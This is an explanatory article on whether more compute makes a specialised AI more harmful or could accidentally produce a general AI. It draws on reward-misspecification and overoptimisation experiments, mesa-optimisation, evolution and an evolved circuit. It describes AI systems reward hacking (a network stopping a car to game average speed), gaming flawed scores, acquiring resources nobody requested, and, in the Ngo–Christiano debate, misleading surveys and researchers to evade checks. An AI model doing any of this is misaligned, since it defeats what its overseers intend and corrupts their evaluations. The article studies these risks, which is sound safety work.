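# Giving a specialised AI more computing power: greater harm, and the accidental creation of a general AI

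## The two claims about compute, and the ideas they rest on

A specialised artificial intelligence (AI), also called narrow AI, is a computer system competent at one kind of task, such as playing chess, predicting the structure of a protein or proving theorems. A general AI can learn or perform most kinds of cognitive task, including ones its builders never considered. Many specialised systems work by generating a large number of candidate answers and keeping those that score well. More computing power lets them search through more candidates. Writers on AI safety have asked whether this makes a specialised system more dangerous, and whether a large enough search could produce a general system by accident.

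An engineering firm might use a program to design amplifiers, the circuits that make a weak electrical signal stronger. The program generates a layout, simulates it, scores it on how strongly it amplifies and how few parts it needs, and starts the next round from the best layouts. Running overnight on one machine, it produces usable designs. With a thousand times the computing power, it could test a thousand times as many layouts in a night, try layouts with many more parts, or run a slower, more accurate simulation of each layout. The firm would very likely get better amplifiers.

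People who worry about giving a specialised AI more computing power make two separate claims. The first is that if the program misbehaves, it does more damage with more computing power. The second is that the harder the program searches, the more likely it is to accidentally produce a general system whose goals nobody chose. Either claim can be true without the other. A program that designs circuits might do more damage with every upgrade and never produce anything except circuits, while a different program's search might produce a general system after years of harmless work.

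### Compute, search and scores

Compute is the number of calculations a system uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A system can use compute at two stages. In training, a procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well; in running, the finished system works on a new problem. The amplifier program has no training stage, so all its compute goes into the night's run. If the firm adds a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) to propose promising layouts, part of the compute goes into training that network. Longer training changes how the system designs circuits, while a longer run changes only the circuit it produces.

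Both stages are searches in the broad sense that they generate or adjust candidates and keep those that score well. Evolution is also a search in this sense. People use search when they can recognise a good answer but cannot write one down. A programmer who wants a program to play better chess than she does cannot tell it which moves to make. She can only have it look for winning moves, which means she can no longer predict what they will be.

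The search space is the set of candidates that a search could return. If the firm restricts its program to amplifiers of fifty parts, the search space is enormous but contains only small circuits. If a program searches over computer code instead, its search space contains every program short enough to fit, whatever that program does.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search selects. Keeping the best of a million candidates is stronger selection than keeping the best of ten. One way to measure it is to count how many times the number of candidates must be halved to leave one, which is about 3.3 times for ten candidates and about 20 for a million. A thousandfold increase in candidates therefore adds about ten halvings, whatever the starting number. This measure is rough, because a search that builds on its earlier candidates selects more strongly with the same number of tries.

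The score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. The engineers want an amplifier that works for years in a customer's radio, but their program selects designs that amplify well in simulation and use few parts.

### Why a capable system need not share human goals

An AI is unfriendly if pursuing its goals harms people, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The term goes back to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, used "Friendly" for an AI of benevolent design. An unfriendly AI need not be malicious, since it can harm people while pursuing some other goal.

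A system clever enough to do great harm would not necessarily see that it should not. Knowing how the world works lets a system predict the results of its actions, but doesn't determine which results it prefers. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, observed that even a system with a perfect understanding of human values would not necessarily adopt them. People likewise understand what evolution selected them for without adopting it as their goal, and still eat sugar, for example. Yudkowsky (2006) pictured a map of all possible minds on which humanity fills one tiny circle, and suggested that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. These arguments don't establish the probability that a system which emerged from a search for amplifiers would be hostile, but they remove the usual grounds for expecting it to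 be kind.

### The claim about harm

Suppose the engineers forgot to include temperature in their score, which covers only amplification and parts, because all the amplifiers they know run cool. A weak search tends to find an ordinary amplifier, so the omission does no damage. A search through a thousand times as many layouts may find one that gains a little extra amplification by running its parts close to the point of failure. Krakovna credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general argument that when an objective leaves out variables that matter to people, an optimisation process is likely to push those variables to extreme values. Her example is a self-driving car whose only instruction is to reach the airport as fast as possible, and whose objective gives no weight to speed limits or pedestrians. Better planning would make such a car more dangerous to pedestrians.

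The claim applies to faults in the objective, because extra compute makes the system better at pursuing the objective without correcting it. Extra compute can fix other faults. If a layout fails because the simulation was crude, more compute allows a better simulation, which removes the fault. A faulty objective also harms people only if its effects can reach them. A chess program with a thousand times the compute wins more games, but its moves affect only the game. An overheating amplifier can start a fire, but only after somebody has manufactured it and plugged it in.

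How steeply harm rises with compute is less clear. Krakovna thought that the unintended consequences of a general AI, which would be more opaque and more powerful than a narrow one, would likely be far worse. But she was comparing two kinds of system, so her remark applies to a circuit-designing AI given more compute only to the extent that power alone explains the difference. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and argue that different types dominate at each level. If they are right, a record of small accidents at one level is a poor guide to the next. However, their paper only classifies scenarios, so it can't show how fast harm rises with compute.

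Nobody has a general rule for predicting how much extra compute will improve an AI's performance. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered a closely related question, how fast an AI could improve. He listed the kinds of evidence people use to address it, including human evolution, the growth of computing hardware and the record of chess programs, and discussed disputes over how to interpret that evidence. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns on investment so that it could be tested against history. Chess is among the easier cases because wins and losses give a clear measure of performance. For most tasks, researchers have to find the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute by experiment.

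### The claim about generality

This claim depends on what fraction of the search space consists of general systems that would outscore every specialised candidate. If this fraction is *p* and the search draws candidates at random, the chance of drawing at least one such system in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a billion, a million tries give a chance of about 0.1 per cent. A thousand times the compute gives a billion tries, and the chance rises to about 63 per cent. If *p* is one in 10^30, the same upgrade multiplies the chance by a thousand but leaves it far too small to matter. If *p* is zero, because the search space contains only fifty-part amplifiers, no amount of compute makes any difference.

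The claim that "more compute raises the chance" is true of this toy search whenever *p* is above zero, but it is nearly uninformative until someone can say how large *p* is. Nobody has measured *p* for any practical search space. Real searches also don't draw candidates at random. If each small improvement scores a little better than the last, a search can reach candidates that random drawing would never find, as natural selection did. But it can also get stuck on a good specialised answer.

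For a search to produce a general system, the search space must include one, and it must also score better than the specialised systems. A program designing amplifiers would discard a general-purpose computer in the first round, because it has far too many parts and makes a bad amplifier. Extra compute also improves the specialised systems, since a search that can reach general systems can also reach much better narrow ones. Generality is an advantage when the task is so varied that one broad ability takes fewer resources than a long list of separate tricks. The claim is therefore weakest for tasks like amplifier design and becomes stronger as the task widens.

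### Three routes to an accidental general system

**Inside the trained system.** Training a neural network is a search over settings of its internal numbers. A network that proposes layouts might score highly because it has memorised patterns, or because training has found settings that make it try out alternatives internally and compare them before it answers. In the second case, the network is a learned optimiser, a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the concern that even if training pushes towards exactly what the developers want, the resulting optimiser will typically not aim at exactly the same thing. However, an optimiser need not be general, and one that looks several moves ahead in chess may know nothing apart from chess. To become general by this route,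 a network that only reacts would have to learn to search, and then go from searching in one domain to competence in most, so evidence that it searches is not evidence that it is becoming general.

A general AI could appear in what the search returns, even though the program doing the searching stays narrow. A circuit of fifty parts is too small for that, but a big enough circuit can be a computer with a program built in, and a search over computer code could return a program that learns. Similarly, a planning system that has to cut a factory's power bill might return a plan that includes running a piece of software, and the staff may run it without understanding what it does. On this route, the compute that matters is what the system uses while running, so a limit on training compute would not cover it.

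**Through managing its own search.** Suppose the firm lets its program decide how to spend the night's compute, for instance which layouts to simulate for longer. This is ordinary engineering, and it gives the program a second task, managing a search. Suppose the program can also start more machines, rent capacity or rewrite its own code. Choices that bring in more resources lead to better amplifiers, so they score well, and the program begins to acquire resources although nobody asked it to. Krakovna counts resource acquisition among the drives that sufficiently advanced systems would develop by default, whatever their objective, because a system with any goal could always use more data centres. Building on earlier work by the AI theorist Steve Omohundro, she starts from a system that is already advanced and explains why a program that can foresee the benefit of more machines would try to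 get them. Whether a circuit-design program would come to foresee that benefit merely from running longer is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on which actions its builders allow.

### Where the worry came from

The oldest of these ideas, which did not concern compute, dates from 31 December 2003, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked members of SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI, why humans do not reliably act to spread their genes. He argued that genes had kept human behaviour in line with that goal through desires built into the brain and beliefs that children learn early. Birth control got round the desires, and ideas that spread ever faster after the invention of printing weakened the beliefs. He expected a superintelligent AI to get round its makers' constraints just as easily, but saw some hope in keeping such systems from exchanging ideas, especially about philosophy.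 When he reposted the message much later as *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, Dai thought it had aged well apart from that hopeful last paragraph. Hardly anyone had noticed it, and he believed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation where Yudkowsky works, had probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

Yudkowsky (2008) brought compute into the argument in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He feared that researchers would assemble an AI from algorithms that happened to work, without deeply understanding the whole, and would believe without good grounds that it was friendly. He argued that better hardware makes this easier, because brute force can replace insight, so the minimum understanding people need to build an AI falls as computers improve. His extreme case was natural selection,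 which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. He saw no similar reason why faster computers would help make an AI friendly. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises a similar argument that with more hardware, builders are likely to need less understanding and to rely more on brute force.

Yudkowsky called it extremely questionable that large computers are what makes AI possible, and he doubted that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce anything like a thousandfold increase in intelligence. But he warned against relying on that doubt without a calculation to support it, and noted that the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. His argument is also about an industry, in which cheap compute changes who can build what. It applies to a single specialised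 system through brute force, which is search with a great deal of compute and little insight.

The claim about generality took something close to its present form in *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, it was published "probably in 2016". The article argues that a system under enough optimisation pressure can turn into an optimiser or even an intelligence. It calls the result a "daemon", which most researchers now call a mesa-optimiser, after a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The article is mainly about a general AI losing control of something its own internal or external searches have produced. The reasoning isn't limited to general AIs, but the article's only actual case is natural selection, and one case isn't enough to show how much pressure is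 needed. In a note below the text, a reader who signed as Eli asked how often the new optimiser would be more powerful than the system that produced it, and said he had conflicting intuitions about the answer.

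## Reward experiments: how more compute increases the harm from a wrong objective

The claim about harm is easier to test than the claim about generality. Researchers can build a simulated task with two scores, train a system on one, and keep the other, which represents what people want, for checking the result. They then make the system more capable and see how both scores change. Two papers from 2022 describe different experiments of this kind. The networks were small by 2026 standards, but later researchers have found the same pattern in newer systems, as well as ways to avoid it.

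### Larger networks and the wrong score

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Reward hacking is when the program exploits a gap between the reward and what its designers want. The researchers used four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks, each a mistake that a sensible designer might make. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four used the wrong quantity as a stand-in, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

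In one version of the traffic task, cars from a slip road have to merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving moves most of the cars, and the network sets the acceleration of the rest. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the network for the average speed of all the cars, which seems equivalent. A small network learns to merge, and the highway cars slow down a little to let its car in. A larger network stops its car on the slip road and keeps it there. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber the others, no longer have to brake, so the average speed goes up. But the average commute gets much longer, because the passengers in the stopped car are stuck.

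A made-up example shows how average speed can rise while the average journey gets longer. Suppose twenty cars on the highway and one on the slip road each have 15 kilometres to go. If the car on the slip road merges, all of them drive at 90 kilometres per hour and arrive in ten minutes. If it stays put, the other twenty drive at 100, and the average speed rises to about 95, even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if that car waits an hour before setting off, the average journey takes almost twelve minutes. A longer wait would lengthen the average journey further, without limit, but the stopped car would still lower the average speed only by its own small share.

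Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the network's size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. With five of the nine faulty rewards, larger networks earned more reward but did worse on the true score. In four of those cases, the true score fell abruptly at some size because the network switched to a different strategy, as the larger network did when it stopped the car. The researchers call these sudden changes phase transitions.

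The researchers also tried other ways of making a program more capable. On Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training at first raised both the reward and the true score, then raised the reward while lowering the true score. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the reward about the same and lowered the true score. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the network better information but lowered the true score slightly. Only larger networks and longer training use more compute in the ordinary sense, so the danger seems to come from capability in general, and adding compute is one way to increase capability.

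The true score may not have measured harm in two of the tasks. In the epidemic task, the faulty reward left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when the public could see little sign of infection, but they kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which many people would call good policy. In the diabetes task, the faulty reward was the patient's health risk and the true score was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin still cost more than it saved. A patient who could afford it might well prefer the larger network.

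The other four faulty rewards did not cause this damage as networks grew. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the program for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the true score rose too. (Some programs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived by doing nothing.) A wrong objective therefore does no harm when pursuing it well also achieves the right one.

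Designers will find it hard to tell in advance which case they are in. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the two scores in most of the cases where reward hacking occurred. Only the merging task had a negative correlation. A designer who checked the reward on an early version of the system would usually have found it reasonable. The researchers also tested automatic detectors that compared each network with a smaller one people had already approved, and every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

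### How far a search can push before the true score falls

Network size is an indirect measure of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it directly in language models, which are networks that write text. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people often enough would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and scored those answers with the large one.

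They used two kinds of search. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the search had moved the model's answers from where they started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* selection it depends only on the number of answers:

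KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* for the square root of this quantity and *R* for the true score, which starts at zero, the results fitted two formulas:

Best-of-*n* selection: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α measures how much the search gains at first, and β measures how quickly those gains turn into losses. Both curves rise and then fall. The first is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

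By these formulas, extra compute spoils the results of plain repeated sampling only slowly. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2. If the true score peaked at 1,000 answers, the search would need about 50 billion to lose all its gains, assuming the formula held that far. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and in these experiments *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. It also needed a larger *d* than best-of-*n* selection, both to improve the answers and to spoil them, so *d* alone is a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

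Compute used to improve the score itself had the opposite effect. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also improved the true score, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped very little. A firm with a thousand times the compute could use some of it to build a better score, and the net effect would depend on how it divided the compute between improving the score and optimising for it.

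The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one started out better but over-optimised by about the same amount. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. In the traffic task, a small network may have been unable to learn the trick with the stopped car, whereas both language models could presumably write the kind of answer the reward model overrated. Two model sizes are too few to settle the question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer training methods that have no separate reward model. With those methods, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer, so greater size can reduce over-optimisation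 as well as increase it.

Gao and colleagues noted that their experiments leave out any difference between what people say they prefer and what they want, because the true score came from another network. They also did not expect models of that time to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that the trends their formulas describe might no longer hold once models could.

### Rare exploits and random error

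A score can contain different kinds of error, and more search makes only some of them worse. Suppose the score equals true quality plus a random error unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues show that if quality follows a bell curve, and the error either does too or stays within narrow bounds, a fixed share of every gain in score is a real gain. The share is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

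where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error varies as much as the quality, half of each gain is real. The winner is less good than its score suggests, but a larger search still finds a better one.

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, such as an amplifier that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulator, and that an exploit always gets the highest score. With *p* = 1/10,000, the earlier formula for random drawing, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives the chance of finding at least one exploit among *N* candidates. The table combines the two kinds of error to show the average true quality of the winning design, in standard deviations above a typical candidate. It assumes that the random error varies as much as the quality and that an exploit is worth no more than a typical candidate.

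| Candidates | Chance of finding an exploit | Quality with random error only | Quality with the exploit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The last column rises and falls, like the curves in the experiments. An engineer who tested the program with 100 candidates a night would almost never see the exploit and would have good reason to expect better results from a bigger search. If the exploit is harmful, say ten standard deviations worse than a typical candidate, the decline starts at a smaller search size. A search of 1,000 candidates then does worse on average than a search of 100, and a search of 10,000 does far worse than picking a design at random.

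A safety check can reject exploits before the search selects the best-scoring candidate. If it catches 99 in every 100, *p* falls to one in a million, and a search of a million candidates again has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one exploit that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) treats such checks as imperfect proxies and proposes limiting how strongly the search can favour unusual candidates among those that pass. A search that builds on its earlier candidates may find an exploit that passes the check sooner than random drawing would, if a partial exploit scores slightly better than a legitimate design.

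Some errors are systematic and common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a reward into a true part and a spurious part, which raters happened to favour but which is unrelated to whether an answer is acceptable. In one of its examples, training on the reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict them well. The misleading correlations that Pan and colleagues found are a similar problem.

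### Compute at run time since 2025

Since 2022, developers have begun to spend far more compute on running their models, for instance by having a model write many answers or reason at length before it replies. Researchers have therefore returned to best-of-*n* selection. Huang (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this method suffers from reward hacking when *n* is large and the reward model is imperfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derived conditions under which optimising too hard for a faulty reward inevitably makes the results worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the familiar rise and then fall in accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems as the number of answers grew.

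All three papers also found ways to avoid or reduce the damage. Huang's method makes pessimistic estimates where the reward is uncertain, and provably doesn't get worse as the number of answers grows. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* starts from the idea that reward models are unreliable on answers unlike their training data, and its accuracy kept improving with more answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tunes how strongly the search favours high scores, so that it stops near the point where the answers are best. More compute made the answers worse only because the selection rule picked the highest score without allowing for errors in it. However, somebody has to choose the more cautious rule, and a firm that has only run small searches may have seen no reason to.

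The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained several models on data that included some reward hacking, and built a monitor to look for signs of it in the models' internal activity. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened those signs in the Llama and Falcon families, but in Qwen models the effect was weaker or reversed. The monitor measures a tendency inside the model, so these results provide little evidence about how much damage the answers would do.

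Wrong objectives are still common in training. Developers often reward a model for reaching the correct final answer, whether it derived that answer or guessed it. Under such a reward, guessing is always better than giving up. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this may be why models asked hard science questions sometimes guess an answer and then check that it fits, and proposes a controlled training experiment to test the idea.

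### A definition of catastrophe

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses optimisation that continues without limit. In its model, people assign each possible state of the world a value *f*, and an AI assigns it a value *g*. The AI begins with some probability for every state, and an optimiser shifts that probability towards states with high *g*. An optimiser with power *k* = 0 changes nothing, and increasing *k* never lowers the expected value of *g*. As *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states where *g* is close to its maximum.

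Let η be a level of human value that is at least as high as the worst state and lower than the best. The AI's value function *g* is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser,

lim sup E[*f*] ≤ η as *k* → ∞.

In words, once the AI is powerful enough, the expected value to people stays at or below η, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If η is the value of the worst state, the function is called simply "catastrophic". The definition is strict, because it excludes value functions that ruin the world under some optimisers and improve it under others.

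The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning and crashing. The AI gives the first three states the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. One of the paper's optimisers multiplies the probability of each state by *e*^(*kg*), where *g* is the AI's value for that state and a larger *k* means stronger optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to one. It starts with all four states equally likely, which gives an expected human value of 0.50. At *k* = 10 the probability of a crash is 70 per cent and the expected value is 0.26. At *k* = 50 the crash is almost certain and the expected value is about 0.006.

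A single misjudged state was enough for catastrophe, and Cross and colleagues prove that the same is true in any finite world where people consider no state perfect. A test that allowed even one disagreement would let some catastrophic value function through. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so the test could not allow even one error in a million. If people consider many states perfect, the test can be more lenient. In a continuous world, where the test also ignores small differences in value, no test of this kind is strict enough. The paper therefore recommends limiting optimisation pressure, for instance with quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options.

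These theorems show that catastrophic value functions can pass such a test, but not how often training would produce one. The model also assumes that the AI can reach any state of the world, whereas a specialised system controls only a few things.

### From a score to a weapon

In 2020, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and its scientist Fabio Urbina decided to try it with their own program, MegaSyn, which proposes and scores molecules and normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous ones. They reversed that part of the objective. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, the program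 produced 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a wake-up call for companies that use AI to look for drugs. The experiment shows how dangerous a specialised system can become when somebody reverses its objective, even with little compute. An old desktop computer was enough, so in this case the choice of objective mattered much more than the amount of search. The program remained specialised in designing molecules.

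The list was still far from causing any harm. Its 40,000 entries were predictions, and the team chose not to narrow them down or test any of them. Over-optimisation also affects people with bad intentions, since the molecules with the highest predicted toxicity are likely to include some that the software overrates. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that people in past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought such software could still speed up the work. A larger search would have produced a longer list without making the later steps any easier. The team suggested screening users and limiting how many molecules each could request, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature until someone showed that the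 software helps people build weapons.

### Whether narrow systems can do lasting damage

Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, debated whether optimising for a measurable goal could do lasting damage to society. Christiano had described a slow catastrophe in which automated systems get better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than safety. He expected these systems to gain influence until human deliberation no longer determined where society was heading.

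Ngo doubted that a narrow system could do this. To keep reported crime low while crime rises, a system would have to distort surveys and mislead researchers and journalists who were trying to discover the truth. That takes broad reasoning and long-term planning, so a system that could do it would be an ordinary case of a general AI with bad goals. He also thought it would be easier to teach such a system a vague goal, such as keeping people safe, so there would be less need for a crude measure. And he expected people to stop using a technology that was plainly doing enormous harm, since governments already regulate banks and hospitals to guard against much smaller risks.

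Christiano replied that he had never said the systems would be narrow, and that his argument didn't depend on it. He accepted that they might bring great benefits. He was concerned that people, who are now almost the only ones deliberately steering the future, would come to share that role with systems that steer towards something else.

They then discussed the Facebook news feed, which Ngo described as steering society weakly towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which "steers" the world towards more toast. If polarisation is a side effect of showing people what they click on, a better feed won't necessarily cause more of it, just as a better toaster won't fill the world with toast. He thought A/B testing was much closer to real steering. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the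 one that does better on some measure. The more users it tests on and the longer it measures the effects, the more its choices push the future towards whatever it measures. He agreed with Ngo, though, that such a system could steer the very long-term future only if it could generalise beyond what it had been tested on.

Using more compute for search makes a harmful effect worse if causing the harm improves the score, as stopping the car did in the traffic task. A side effect that contributes nothing to the score may stay the same or shrink as the system improves.

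Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether later checks would catch the harm. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback used in training from feedback that is harder to collect, such as a year-long study of a system's effects once it is in use. He argued that a system that had only learned to satisfy the first kind would have no particular ability to cheat the second, so people would notice the damage and fix it. Christiano expected a smaller gap, because developers want systems to pass the harder checks too and will adjust their training until they do. He added that even a year-long study only measures how things look. Ngo answered that anyone who learns from year-long studies gets very few attempts, so any pressure to cheat them would be weak.

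The 2022 experiments partly support both Christiano and Ngo. In the traffic task, the reward was a useful stand-in for the true goal until a larger network learned the trick, which is the sort of failure Christiano had in mind. But anyone who looked at the road would have seen the stopped car. Ngo's answer is therefore strongest where damage shows up quickly and people can still reverse it. He allowed that manipulating people might be an exception to his general view. Developers can collect a lot of data on what persuades or addicts users, the task depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly, so a narrow system could become very good at manipulation. He thought AI-driven addiction could become a large public health problem, but not a catastrophe, because most people would learn to avoid the worst products.

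## Natural selection and an evolved circuit: searches that found what nobody asked for

Writers who expect a large search to produce a general AI by accident usually start from natural selection, which produced human intelligence. Engineers have also run far smaller searches with unintended results, including a search for an electronic circuit that produced a radio.

### How natural selection produced minds with their own aims

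In natural selection, the candidates are sets of genes. Each set builds an organism, and its score is how many copies of it reach later generations. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply new candidates. Intelligence raises the score only if it leads to more copies, so a bacterium that divides quickly can score higher than an elephant.

An animal with fixed reactions does well while its surroundings stay the same. When they vary, an animal that can learn, or compare several actions before taking one, has an advantage. As Arbital describes it, genes came to specify a brain that did its own optimising. Animals knew nothing of genes, but they wanted food, warmth and sex, and in the conditions they lived in then, those wants usually led to offspring.

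Human ancestors then began to create and share knowledge, which grew much faster than genes could change. People used it to alter the conditions in which their desires had evolved. Contraception, an example Wei Dai gave in 2003, lets people have sex without having children.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes Yudkowsky's description of about 50,000 years of rapid human development, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in. Even farming did not immediately separate what people wanted from what spread their genes. Contraception arrived only near the end, in a quick burst of new technology. Someone who had studied humans for the first 49,000 years would have had good reason to think that human wants reliably led to more humans.

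Natural selection met both conditions for producing a general system, because its search space contained one and, in at least one lineage, that system outscored narrower rivals. But almost every other species is a specialist of some kind, so even a search this large rarely found general intelligence.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that Layzell ran on physical circuits. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a part that stores charge, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell gave the search only ten transistors, plugged into a board of electronic switches. For each circuit, a computer set the switches to connect the transistors and then measured the output.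 A genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection, combined the best circuits to make the next generation.

If the output varied more than 60 times a second, the circuit's score was

score = *a* + *k* × (lowest *f* / highest *f*) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over twenty measurements, *T* is the target frequency and *k* is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target, and the fraction rewards a steady frequency. Slower outputs earned only *a*. Layzell rewarded strength because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search no partial successes to improve. With *a* in the score, a circuit that only amplified noise earned something.

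Half of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, within one per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. They scored well because the twenty measurements took only two milliseconds in all, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time.

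These circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board as a radio aerial. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) carries press coverage in which Bird guesses that a single mutation made the difference. Layzell had set the limit of 60 so that hum from the British mains, which alternates 50 times a second, would not count as oscillation, but the limit did not exclude signals from computers.

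Other circuits in Layzell's experiments depended on their surroundings in similar ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current leaked to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In a typical oscillator, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

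The search space therefore extended beyond the ten transistors to the switches, the board and whatever electrical signals reached them. Limiting the number of parts does not fully confine a search if the parts can interact in ways the designer has not considered. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the programmer would have had to include the radio waves beforehand. Simulation prevents a search from using physical signals the programmer left out, although the search can still exploit errors in the simulator.

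The circuit was still not general, because it amplified only one signal and needed those computers nearby. Bird and Layzell concede that such circuits "do not always generalise well" and compare them to organisms in unchanging habitats, where efficient specialists thrive. The oscillator's environment was similarly unchanging, since it faced the same two-millisecond test every time. They write that general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings vary a great deal.

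Computing power had little to do with the result. The apparatus took about eight milliseconds to set up a circuit, let it settle and measure it, so it could test roughly a hundred a second. A brief test and a score that rewarded noise were enough to make this modest search go wrong, though Bostrom later used the case in an argument about much more powerful searches.

### How much compute natural selection used

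If evolution is the precedent for an accidental general AI, the compute it used is a natural starting point for estimating how large a search would have to be. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a report on how much compute it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated the human brain as a proof of concept and considered six ways of counting the compute behind it. Her "evolution anchor" counts all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons.

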